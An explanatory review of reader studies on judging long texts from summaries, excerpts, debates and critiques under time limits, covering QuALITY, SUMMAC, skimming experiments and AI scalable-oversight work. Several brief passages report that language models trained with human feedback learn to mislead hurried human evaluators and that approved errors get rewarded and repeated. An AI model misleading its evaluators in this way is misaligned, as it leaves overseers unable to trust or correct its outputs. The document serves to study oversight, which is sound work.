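# Judging Long Texts from Summaries, Excerpts and Critiques under Time Limits: What Reader Studies Show

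## What these experiments test and how they are scored

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave a small group of paid readers five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a short story of about 5,000 words. The story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so the readers could not finish it. They could use a chat window beside the text to ask an AI assistant for a summary, a quotation or an opinion. The assistant had the whole story in its input but, working alone, got about four in ten such questions wrong. Readers then had to pick one of four answers and state how sure they were.

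Many people judge long texts under similar limits. Reviewers screen papers from their abstracts, and companies that train AI models pay people to rate answers they have only a few minutes to check. Researchers have run experiments on such readers since the 1990s, at first to test whether automatic summaries were useful, and later to test whether people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check in full. The experiments measure how much accuracy readers lose, and how much time they save, by not reading everything.

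### The common design

In most of the experiments, a reader answers a question about a full document, called the source text, usually under a time limit. The reader gets condensed material, which either replaces the source text or guides the reader through it. This material can be a summary, word-for-word excerpts, arguments, or a critique that points out a specific flaw. The experimenters count a reference answer as correct and compare readers who worked under different conditions.

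Every score depends on the reference answer. For the story questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used the majority vote of people who had read the whole text without a time limit, and discarded questions that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. A reader scored as wrong has therefore disagreed with several careful readers, which is close to being mistaken when the question is about what happens in a plot. Careful readers disagree more about whether a book or a grant proposal is good, so the reference answer is a weaker standard for those questions.

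The AI experiments use a time limit to keep readers less informed than the assistant. Bowman and colleagues wanted this gap, plus an answer key that would show when the assistant had misled readers. They took the design from a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts. A five-minute limit is an easy way to create the gap, since readers can't finish the story in that time. But it is an imperfect substitute for a lack of expertise, because readers can still search the story for a phrase the assistant has quoted, as some participants did. Someone who lacks the expertise to follow an argument may have nothing comparable to check.

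Comparisons are easiest to interpret when the conditions differ in only one thing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave readers 90 seconds per question in three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with excerpts, and the passage with the same excerpts and written arguments for two competing answers. Each reader worked in all three conditions, in a balanced order, and never judged the same question twice. Any difference between the first two conditions comes from the excerpts, and any further difference in the third comes from the arguments.

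### Three different tasks

The experiments look alike on the page, but readers in them do one of three things.

In some experiments, such as the five-minute story experiment, the reader answers a question about the text. The chance level, meaning the accuracy from guessing alone, is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

In other experiments, the reader decides whether the text is relevant or good. The survey *Summarization from Medical Documents* describes the usual test of relevance, in which judges see a topic with either a document or its summary and decide whether the document bears on the topic. The summary does well if the judges who saw it make, on average, the same decisions as the judges who saw the document. People do the same task when they screen papers from abstracts.

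In the remaining experiments, the reader decides whether someone else's answer or summary is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed readers a passage, a question with two options, and a model's argument for the option it chose. Readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people look for flaws in summaries. They also trained their models on three separate tasks: producing an answer, judging whether an answer has flaws, and stating a flaw in words.

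A result on one task need not hold on another, because the tasks draw on different information. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested this in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, using news articles that each had nine summaries, one written by a person and eight by software. When readers answered specific questions, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 0.51 with the full article to 0.24 with a summary. When readers assigned topic labels to articles, the score was 0.88 with the full article and 0.89 with a summary. Both tasks took about 60% less time with summaries. A summary preserves the general impression of an article but often omits the date or name that a question asks for. The contrast between the tasks is more useful than the sizes of these effects, which may not apply to long documents or current models because the texts were short and the software dates from 2022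 or earlier.

The same experiment shows that writing the questions from a summary favors people who read that summary. In a second version, Pu and colleagues wrote the questions from the human summary instead of the article. Readers of that summary now scored 0.54, and readers of the full article only 0.32. Part of the reason is that the answer key also came from the summary, so an answer that was correct according to the article could be marked wrong.

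Checking someone else's work is also difficult because the flaw may lie in what is missing. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom when it actually takes place in the video game Minecraft. The summary reads smoothly and is internally consistent, so only someone who has seen the story, or a critique from someone who has, can know that the setting is wrong. A reader who can answer questions well from a summary may therefore be unable to tell whether the summary is any good.

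Results can also fail to carry over within a single task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) followed up Bowman and colleagues' experiment on topics where readers were unlikely to know anything the model did not. The assisted groups in this follow-up had no overall advantage.

### The scores

To illustrate the scores, suppose that two groups of readers check 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong, and must accept or reject each one. One group uses procedure A and the other uses procedure B.

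| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that agree with the reference answers. Out of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, readers using procedure A correctly accept 45 and correctly reject 35, while readers using procedure B correctly accept 35 and correctly reject 45. Accuracy is 80% under both procedures. The false positive rate is the share of the 50 wrong answers that readers accept, and the false negative rate is the share of the 50 right answers that they reject.

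The two procedures have the same accuracy, but procedure A lets through three times as many wrong answers. Which one is preferable depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone screening papers for a review may prefer A, because a later stage will catch the bad papers but nobody will recover a rejected good one. Someone approving work that nobody will look at again should prefer B.

Whether the two procedures are equally accurate also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If 90 of the 100 answers were wrong and readers kept the same error rates, accuracy would be 72% under procedure A and 88% under procedure B. In many of the experiments, half the answers are wrong, which is rare in real work, so a designer should look for the two error rates and apply them to the share of wrong answers expected in practice.

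*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern. It tested consultancy, in which a consultant who has read a story argues for one answer and a reader who has not read the story decides whether to believe them. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Readers were 74% accurate when the consultant was a person and 80% accurate when it was the AI model GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant. But readers accepted 40% of the wrong answers that people argued for, and only 13% of those that GPT-4 argued for. These rates are rough because each is based on a few dozen sessions, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

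A reader can make a false positive error only when the task involves accepting or rejecting something. When a reader picks one of four options, all errors are of the same kind, so accuracy is the main measure to report. This is another reason not to treat a question-answering result as evidence about approving other people's work.

When readers can abstain, or decline to decide, their measured accuracy depends on how the experimenters score abstentions. Suppose that a reader abstains on 20 of 100 answers and is right about 68 of the other 80. Accuracy is 85% if the experimenters leave out the abstentions and 68% if they count them as errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, let readers who were checking facts in AI-written sentences select "Can't confidently assess", but scored that reply as incorrect. Wen and colleagues asked for a confidence level and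 treated 50% as not approving the answer. Under that rule, an undecided reader gets credit whenever the answer is wrong, so if 12 of the 20 abstentions in the example fell on wrong answers, accuracy would be 80%. A study that permits abstention is therefore hard to use unless it states its scoring rule.

Calibration is how closely readers' stated confidence matches their accuracy. To measure it, Bowman and colleagues grouped judgments by stated confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. Suppose a reader is "certain" 50 times and right 43 times (86%), "80% sure" 30 times and right 24 times (80%), and "60% sure" 20 times and right 13 times (65%). The gaps are 14, 0 and 5 points, and the average is about 6. Although the average is small, the largest gap is among the "certain" judgments, which the reader would be least inclined to double-check.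 Good calibration lets a manager send the doubtful cases to someone with more time.

The last score is time per judgment, which can be shorter than the time limit. Readers in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues had 90 seconds, but the median reader finished in 69 seconds with the passage alone and in 54 seconds with excerpts added. Neither figure includes the hours that other people spent reading the passages and choosing the excerpts.

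Some experimenters combine several of these measures. Michael and colleagues scored readers by taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer and subtracting 0.05 for each additional round they requested. Before that deduction, a reader who puts 80% on the correct answer scores −0.32, and one who puts 20% on it scores −2.32. A reader who declares a 50–50 guess at the outset scores −1. Readers facing human consultants were right about three times in four but averaged −1.24, worse than the 50–50 guess, because the score drops with each extra round and drops sharply for confident mistakes.

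### Why AI researchers took up the question

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, because asking a person about every output would cost far too much. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared clips one or two seconds long and needed three to five seconds per comparison. For long texts, by contrast, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that each data point would be more than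 50 times as expensive if people had to read a whole book to write or judge one summary.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described it as a shortage of time. A user who inspected a robot's work for a few hours would know how good it was, but nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on signals that take less time to collect. Bowman and colleagues define the problem by ability, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the quantity of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before its content is beyond experts. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report AI writing 75% or more of their new code. Reviewers' mistakes are more serious in training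 than in ordinary screening, because an error that people approve earns a reward and the model learns to repeat it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the mistakes left after such training will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

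## Fixing the baselines: readers with the full text, untimed and timed

Suppose readers who see only a summary of a document answer 70% of the questions about it correctly. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how readers with the whole document score. If they get 72% with unlimited time, relying on the summary lowered accuracy very little, but if they get 95%, it lowered accuracy a lot. And if readers who skim the whole document for a few minutes get 69%, the summary hardly helped, whatever the untimed readers score.

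An experiment therefore needs two baselines, both from readers who have the full text and no other help. The untimed baseline comes from readers who take as long as they want. The timed baseline comes from readers who work under the same short limit as those who will get the aid. Together they give the share of the lost accuracy that an aid restores:

share restored = (aided accuracy − timed baseline) ÷ (untimed baseline − timed baseline)

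When the timed baseline is 50%, the untimed baseline is 90% and aided readers score 70%, the aid recovers half of the loss caused by the time limit.

Experimenters need a timed baseline to credit any of the readers' accuracy to the aid, because readers might have done as well by skimming the full text. They also need an untimed baseline to tell how much accuracy readers are still losing and whether the questions themselves are flawed. Measuring both before building an aid is worthwhile, because if the two scores are close, the time limit barely lowers accuracy and no aid can show much benefit.

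### The making of QuALITY

Most of the AI oversight experiments take their questions from QuALITY. Pang and colleagues collected 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words for it and used both timed and untimed readers to select the questions. Three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

The work began with 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. They read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four answer options. Two writers worked on every text. They earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not.

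Five other people then tried each question under a time limit. They first read the question and the options, without the text, for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for a phrase. It then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to answer. A blank counted as wrong. One question in ten was a check that a quick search could answer, and readers got 83.8% of these right, so most were evidently trying.

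Next, readers with no time limit read the whole text, answered all 20 questions about it and marked whether each question had a single best answer, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Three readers answered each question in the part of the set meant for training models, and five answered each question in the parts meant for testing them. The reference answer is the option that got more than half the combined votes of these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues dropped a question if no option had such a majority, or if most readers found it ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

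A surviving question belongs to the hard subset if at least three of the five hurried readers got it wrong. There are 3,360 hard questions, almost exactly half of the set. Each question cost $9.10, including spending on discarded ones, for a total of about $61,000.

To estimate human accuracy, Pang and colleagues asked three new readers to answer each of 367 questions, again without a time limit. The majority answer matched the reference answer 93.5% of the time (97.0% on the easy questions and 89.1% on the hard ones). The timed readers had averaged 48.2%.

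Those two figures are not quite comparable, because 93.5% is the score of a panel of three and 48.2% is the score of individuals. If three readers make their mistakes independently, each needs to be right only about 85% of the time for the majority to be right 93.5% of the time. Individual readers agreed with the reference answers 91.2% of the time, but their own votes had helped to decide those answers. A single reader with no time limit probably scores between 85% and 91%, so the time limit lowers an individual's score by rather less than the apparent 45 points.

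The floor is also higher than the chance level of 25%. A language model that saw only the questions and options got 43.3% right, presumably because some wrong options look implausible to anyone. The hurried readers did only five points better, so much of their score may come from sensible guessing rather than skimming. Pang and colleagues did not test people without the text. Study designers should, since it is easy to do and the timed baseline may otherwise be of little use as a measure of reading.

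Experimenters who use only the hard questions need a baseline from new timed readers. By definition, at most two of the original five readers answered each hard question correctly, so their accuracy on the hard subset can't exceed 40%. Some questions enter the subset only because those five readers were unlucky. If any hurried reader has an even chance of answering a question correctly, at least three of five will fail half the time, and the question will be classed as hard. When that happens, those five readers will have averaged 31%, but new readers under the same time limit will average 50%. Comparing aided readers with the original five would therefore make even a useless aid appear to raise accuracy by 19 points on such questions.

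"Hard" also means that the answer is hard to find in 45 seconds, which doesn't imply that a question requires the whole text. The untimed readers judged that a question needed at least a third of the text in 26.1% of their ratings of hard questions and 21.7% of their ratings of easy ones. They agreed poorly on these ratings, but if the ratings are roughly right, a few well-chosen paragraphs would be enough to answer most questions in either half.

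### Who writes the questions

QuALITY's question writers read the full text because those for an earlier, larger dataset, NarrativeQA, had not. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) gathered 1,567 books and film scripts, averaging about 60,000 words and punctuation marks each. The people who wrote the 46,765 questions and answers never saw these texts. They worked from Wikipedia plot summaries, about a hundredth as long, and were told to imagine that they were testing students who had read the full story. Besides the lower cost, Kočiský and colleagues had a good reason to use summaries, which steer writers toward the plot as a whole. Someone who writes questions with a long text open tends to ask about single sentences.

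The method favors people who read summaries. One question about the film *Ghostbusters II* asks how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar. A reader of the script has to infer this from a scene in which a man pulls faces at a baby and compliments Dana on her "good-looking kid". Across the whole set, 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summaries and 30% in the stories. Pu and colleagues measured the same bias directly in their experiment, in which readers of a summary beat readers of the full article once the questions came from that summary.

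NarrativeQA also lacks an untimed baseline for its main task. Kočiský and colleagues obtained a human score by asking a second person to answer each question from the summary and comparing the two answers. They printed the same score beside the models' results on full stories, with a note explaining where it came from. Nobody had answered the questions after reading a whole book, so the results can't show how much a reader loses by reading the summary instead. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of AI models, uses the NarrativeQA questions with the summaries alone, so a good score there is evidence about reading a page or two.

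Whoever writes the questions for testing a summary should therefore have read the source text but not seen the summary.

### What skimmers retain

Early psychology experiments on hurried reading found little sign that skimmers could pick out what mattered. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) describes a 1982 study in which Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at various speeds. As they read faster, their memory for important and unimportant statements worsened about equally. Later experiments with texts of 100 to 500 words gave similar results.

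Duggan and Payne suspected that such short texts contained too little that readers could skip. They also asked whether someone with time to read only half a document should skim all of it or read half of it properly.

Researchers gave 32 students two articles of just over 3,000 words, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, each divided into 11 pages with headings. Every student skimmed one article and read the first or second half of the other at normal speed, with a little over five minutes for each. Finishing a whole article in that time would have required reading 600 words a minute, compared with a normal speed of about 225. The students then judged whether 54 statements were true or false; half were false. The statements covered important points, unimportant details and inferences that a reader could draw from the text.

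| Statements | True ones accepted: skimmed / read half | False ones accepted: skimmed / read half | Accuracy: skimmed / read half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 83% / 67% | 28% / 29% | 77.5% / 69% |
| Unimportant | 70% / 61% | 40% / 32% | 65% / 64.5% |
| Inferences | 77% / 68% | 31% / 27% | 73% / 70.5% |

Because half the statements were false, the accuracy column can be calculated from the other two. Skimmers did clearly better on the important points, but the differences on the other statements were not statistically significant. Skimmers were also more inclined to answer "true" to any statement, which would mean a higher false positive rate in a task where readers approve or reject claims. That bias is less certain, because it reappeared in only one of three further experiments.

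In the second experiment, the comparison group got half of every paragraph instead of half of the article. The advantage of skimming shrank and was no longer significant. On important points, skimmers were 74% accurate, compared with 72% for those who read the first half of each paragraph and 70.5% for those who read the second half. Most of the benefit of skimming therefore seems to come from covering the whole document rather than from skill at finding the best parts.

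Eye tracking showed that skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph, the top of each page and the early pages. Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing, or settling for good enough: a reader stays with a passage until it stops yielding information fast enough, then jumps to the start of the next one. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, they reanalyzed the eye movements and found that readers directed attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result. So choosing what to read probably helps somewhat, but too little to show clearly in the comparison between groups.

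The benefit of skimming also depended on the layout. Skimming had no advantage over reading half the text when Duggan and Payne arranged the pages as a website in which readers could move only up and down a hierarchy. The advantage on important points returned when they added links between neighboring pages and topics. A timed baseline therefore depends partly on how the text is presented, so the aided readers should have the same page layout and search function as the timed readers.

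The experiments show that skimming an article can beat reading half of it, but they can't show how much accuracy skimmers lost, because none of these students read a whole article without a time limit. The students also didn't know what the test would ask, whereas QuALITY's timed readers saw the question first and could search for the answer, much as someone checking a particular fact in a report would. Someone judging the report's overall quality is closer to the students' position.

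### Setting the time limit

Pang and colleagues gave people 45 seconds, enough to skim or search the text but not read it, to identify questions that a quick search could answer. They did not intend the limit as an estimate of how long people would spend on a real document. Later studies allowed more time. Parrish and colleagues chose 90 seconds after piloting limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes, and Bowman and colleagues allowed five, which still kept readers less informed than the assistant.

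The limits are easier to compare as the share of the text that a person could read at 225 words a minute.

| Experiment | Time with the text | Words readable at normal speed | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 40 seconds | 150 | 3% of 5,000 words |
| Parrish and colleagues | 90 seconds | about 340 | 7% of 5,000 words |
| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 675 | 13.5% of 5,000 words |
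| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 1,125 | 22.5% of 5,000 words |
| Duggan and Payne | just over 5 minutes | about 1,200 | 37.5% of 3,200 words |

The timed baseline falls toward the score people could get by guessing without the text if the limit is very short, and rises toward the untimed baseline if the limit is generous. In the second case, an aid can improve scores only a little.

The time limit also changes how much an aid helps, because people need time to use it. In a clinical decision-making study cited by Allen et al., the accuracy gained from a medical search system fell from 32% to 6% as time pressure increased. Readers also adjust their strategy. In *Adaptive browsing* (2012), how people divided their time among several online texts depended on how much time they had, how difficult the texts were and what they wanted to learn. A result at 90 seconds is therefore weak evidence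 about what would happen at ten minutes.

The safest time limit is the time the eventual readers will have, including time spent on the aid. Repeating the experiment with twice as much time would show whether the conclusion depends on the limit.

If readers can interpret a time limit in different ways, the resulting baseline is neither timed nor untimed. *LongBench v2* (2024), a set of questions about long documents for testing AI models, reports scores for human experts who could answer "I don't know" once they had spent more than 15 minutes. They got 53% right on legal documents, in a median time of 13.1 minutes, and 40% right on a set of financial reports, in a median time of 7.0 minutes. Those scores combine questions the experts got wrong with questions they abandoned, so we can't tell from them how well the experts could have done with enough time.

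### Choosing the readers

Differences between readers can be larger than the effect under study. Duggan and Payne scored how well each student told true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing. For important points, the skimmers averaged 1.67 with a standard deviation of 0.74, which is larger than the 0.54 advantage of skimming over reading half the text. For a student with no bias toward answering "true" or "false", scores one standard deviation below and above the average correspond to about 68% and 89% accuracy. Some of that spread is chance, since each score is based on 18 statements.

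Duggan and Payne could detect the effect because every student worked in both conditions. With two separate groups of ten, the margin of error would have been about 0.7, and they would probably have missed it. If separate groups are unavoidable, a designer needs many more readers, or a short reading test beforehand to balance the groups.

Practice is another source of error. The average accuracy of QuALITY's timed readers rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the question writers earned bonuses for questions that such readers would fail. Pang and colleagues attribute the rise to better search strategies. An experimenter who measured the timed baseline in the first week and tested an aid in the last could mistake those 19 points for the effect of the aid. Mixing the conditions throughout the experiment avoids this problem.

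Screening raises the baseline too. Only 45 of the 148 people who took QuALITY's qualifying test passed, and Pang and colleagues removed anyone whose untimed accuracy fell below 75% in a round. The readers also all earned bonuses for correct answers. The untimed score of 93.5% therefore comes from selected, motivated readers, and an organization's own reviewers may not reach it. Screening can also lower a baseline. Bowman and colleagues excluded a speed reader, for whom a five-minute limit was not much of a restriction.

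### AI models on QuALITY now

The best model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 got 55.4% of the questions right. The top system on their leaderboard, last updated in September 2024, had reached 83.1%. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave the whole text to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it got 91.2% on the 2,086 questions of the development set. The human score of 93.5% is based on 367 questions and has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is not clearly higher than GPT-4o's. Newer models are considerably stronger than GPT-4o. *PEEK* (2026) rejected QuALITY as too short and too easy to be a demanding test for AI agents that work with long texts, noting that even small models exceed 70%.

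Some high scores may also come from models that were trained on the answers. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), for instance, a model receives QuALITY stories, questions and correct answers and writes explanations that serve as training data. A model trained on such material may answer correctly without using the story. Pang and colleagues withhold the answers to the test questions, so that part of the set is safer to use.

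The human baselines are still valid, because how well people skim a story doesn't depend on what models can do. But new baselines are harder to collect, since a paid reader who pastes the story into a chatbot will score above 90%.

The change is larger for experiments with a helpful assistant. When Bowman and colleagues ran theirs, the assistant was wrong often enough that readers had errors to catch. Readers who copied GPT-4o's answers today would score about 91%, so good supervision could add only two or three points. QuALITY remains useful when the experimenters make a model defend a wrong answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses it that way, with two AI debaters who have read the story and an AI judge that sees only their exchange.

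Hiding the story from judges, like giving them a short time limit, only partly substitutes for a lack of expertise, because it leaves their ability to reason intact, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore gives the debaters no privileged access to the answers and relies on a difference in ability between Claude Opus 4.5, which argues, and the human judges, who are not experts in the subject. The untimed baseline for such an experiment has to come from experts instead, because unlimited time does not give laypeople the knowledge they lack.

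## Replacing the document with a summary

The most direct way to save readers time is to give them a summary instead of the document. In May 1998 the US government completed SUMMAC, the first large test of this idea, in which 51 professional information analysts judged news articles, mostly from summaries written by software. In *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*, Mani, House and colleagues (1999) concluded that summaries could almost halve decision time with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. They also published enough detail to work out what readers lost by using the summaries.

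### How SUMMAC worked

Sixteen companies, universities and research institutes entered systems. Most systems copied sentences or passages from an article, choosing them by features such as how often their words occurred in it. Each system produced two summaries of every article, one limited to 10% of the article's length and one of any length. The articles ran from 300 to 2,700 words.

Twenty-one analysts did SUMMAC's ad hoc task, deciding whether each document was relevant to a given topic, such as illegal entry into sensitive computer networks. The systems received the topic and tailored their summaries to it. Another 24 analysts did the categorization task, assigning each document to one of five topics or to "none of the above". For this task, the systems were not given the topics and wrote general summaries. The reference answers came from assessors at TREC, a series of conferences on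 text search, who had judged the full articles.

Each analyst judged 1,000 documents: 480 summaries of each length, 20 full articles, and 20 extracts, each the first tenth of an article. The analysts did not know whether a document was a summary or a full article.

Mani and colleagues scored the decisions with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of accepted documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the reader accepts).

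F-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the ad hoc task, 64 of every 100 full articles were relevant. The analysts judged 46 relevant, 38 of them correctly. Precision was 38 ÷ 46, or 83%, and recall was 38 ÷ 64, or 59%. Those rates give an F-score of 0.69, close to the published average of 0.67.

| Ad hoc task | Seconds per decision | F-score | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted |
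|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.67 | 59% | 22% |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 56% | 22% |
| Summary of 10% | 19.8 | 0.53 | 44% | 18% |
| First 10% of the article | 23.2 | 0.42 | 31% | 13% |

With the longer summaries, analysts decided 44% faster and their F-score was 5% lower. With summaries 10% as long as the article, the F-score fell by a fifth, a statistically significant loss. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference (SUMMAC)* (2000), the official overview, rounds the time saved with the longer summaries up to 50% and gives their length as 17% of the article. That is the short end of the range, and summaries from the two most accurate systems averaged 25% and 30%.

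The 10% summaries did better on categorization, cutting decision time by 41%, from 43.1 to 25.5 seconds, while the F-score fell by 14%, from 0.50 to 0.43. The longer summaries kept the F-score at 0.50 but saved no time. SUMMAC's two best-known results therefore come from different summary lengths, and neither length did well on both tasks.

The table also shows that analysts with short summaries rejected more of the relevant documents but did not accept more of the irrelevant ones. In a first screening, such as when experts screen papers from abstracts, rejecting a relevant document is the more harmful mistake.

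F-scores are comparable only when they come from the same documents. The measure doesn't count correct rejections, so someone who accepted every article on the ad hoc task without reading it would have scored 0.78 (100% recall and 64% precision), higher than the 0.67 the analysts scored with the full text.

### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

A difference is statistically significant if it is larger than chance would plausibly produce. In an imprecise experiment, a real and important loss may not be significant. In SUMMAC, two F-scores had to differ by at least 0.10 on the ad hoc task, or 0.09 on categorization, for the difference to be significant.

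Those thresholds can serve as rough margins of error. The observed drop of 0.03 on the ad hoc task could reflect anything from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.13 (almost a fifth of the full-text score). The drop of 0.07 on categorization could reflect anything from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.16 (almost a third of the full-text score). The published losses of 5% and 14% are still the best estimates, but SUMMAC can't rule out much larger ones.

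The margins are wide partly because each analyst judged only 20 full articles. Showing the analysts mostly summaries made sense for a contest between sixteen systems, but it left the full-text baseline imprecise. To show that a summary is good enough, researchers would need to decide first how large a loss is acceptable, then recruit enough readers and show them enough full documents to rule out a larger loss.

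### Whose verdict counts as correct

The size of the loss also depends on the reference answer. In a separate check, 14 SUMMAC analysts judged the same full articles on the ad hoc task. Pairs of analysts agreed 69% of the time, and all 14 agreed on only 17% of the articles. Since analysts disagreed this often even with the full text, some of the "errors" made from summaries must be differences of opinion.

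Dorr, Monz and colleagues (2005), in *A Methodology for Extrinsic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, proposed comparing readers with themselves instead. In their measure, Relevance Prediction, a reader judges an article's relevance first from a summary and later from the full text. The score is the share of articles on which the two judgments match. They argue that this is closer to ordinary browsing, where people want to know whether they themselves will find an article relevant.

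*Task-based evaluation of text summarization using Relevance Prediction* (Hobson, Dorr and colleagues, 2007) describes their experiment more fully. Ten readers judged 60 news articles about three events. Every reader judged each article from its headline, from a summary of at most 75 characters written for the experiment, and finally from the full text. The outside verdicts came from trained annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers.

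| Material | Agreement with outside annotators | Agreement with the reader's own later verdict | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71% | not applicable | 13.4 |
| One-line summary | 68% | 81% | 4.6 |
| Headline | 67% | 76% | 4.6 |

Readers given only the one-line summary score higher when their judgments are compared with their own judgments of the full article than with an outside standard, but the loss from not seeing the article also appears larger. They got 19% of the articles wrong by their own standard, while their score against the outside standard fell by only three points.

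Reading the whole article often changed readers' verdicts but brought them only slightly closer to the annotators'. According to the published counts, readers made 600 judgments from the one-line summaries and reversed 112 of them after reading the articles. They agreed with the annotators 406 times from the summaries and 424 times from the articles, a net gain of 18. Since there were only two possible verdicts, every reversal either created or ended an agreement with the annotators, so 65 reversals must have been toward the annotators' verdict and 47 away from it.

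Some of those reversals probably came from the readers' ordinary inconsistency rather than from the summaries. Dorr and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same person's scores varied widely when they scored again a few weeks later, so judgments from two readings of the full article would not have matched perfectly either. If the readers had judged some full articles twice, the results would have shown how much of the 19% was due to this inconsistency.

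Relevance Prediction also misses any mistake that a reader makes on both the summary and the full text. A reader who misunderstands the topic can get a perfect score, and so can one who answers "relevant" to everything. Relevance Prediction is a reasonable measure for people choosing what to read for themselves. An organization that screens documents for others needs an outside reference answer, and should compare how well summary readers and full-text readers match it. The choice of measure matters less for deciding which of two summaries is better, because both measures scored the same one higher for each of the three events.

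### Tailoring the summary to the question

In Dorr and colleagues' experiment, readers judging by the headline rejected 36% of the articles they later accepted from the full text, compared with 23% when judging by the one-line summary. Many of the headlines were written to attract attention, such as "There he goes again!" But even an informative opening may not help a reader whose interest differs from the author's.

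Sanderson's *Accurate user directed summarization from existing tools* gives an example from SUMMAC's practice material. The topic was the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the article was about a fire in the hills of Oakland, California. The article opened with a helicopter reseeding the burned land and mentioned the agency's housing payments to people affected by the fire only further down. In an informal test, Sanderson and a colleague found 32% of the relevant articles by reading the first tenth of each, and 69% by reading a passage of the same length that software had matched to the topic.

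Tombros and Sanderson (1998), in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, ran a better-controlled test with 20 students in two groups. Each student had five minutes per query to mark the relevant articles in a list of 50 from the *Wall Street Journal*. One group saw each article's title and first few sentences. The other saw up to five sentences from anywhere in the article, chosen partly for how many of the query's words they contained. Both groups could open the full articles.

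Students with the tailored summaries found 66% of the relevant articles among those they examined, compared with 50% for students with the articles' openings. 55% of the articles they marked as relevant were in fact relevant, compared with 44%. They opened the full text of 1.3% of the articles, compared with 24%. Because the tailored summaries were longer, Tombros and Sanderson repeated the test with openings of equal length. The students with openings still found only 48% of the relevant articles, so the advantage came from the choice of sentences in the summary.

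These results show that a tailored summary beats an opening paragraph, but not how close it comes to the full article, because no group had to read the articles in full. The reference answers also favored tailored summaries. TREC assessors counted an article as relevant if even one sentence in it was, and a system that looks for the query's words is well suited to finding that sentence. Sanderson suggests that the same rule may have made SUMMAC's ad hoc task too easy. Word matching would probably help less with judging whether an article's argument is sound, which depends on the whole text.

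### Understanding and remembering

Answering questions about a document usually requires more of its content than deciding whether it is relevant. In *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992) gave people exam passages, either whole or as extracts selected by a simple algorithm, and tested their comprehension. They found no difference and concluded that an extract can be as informative as the original.

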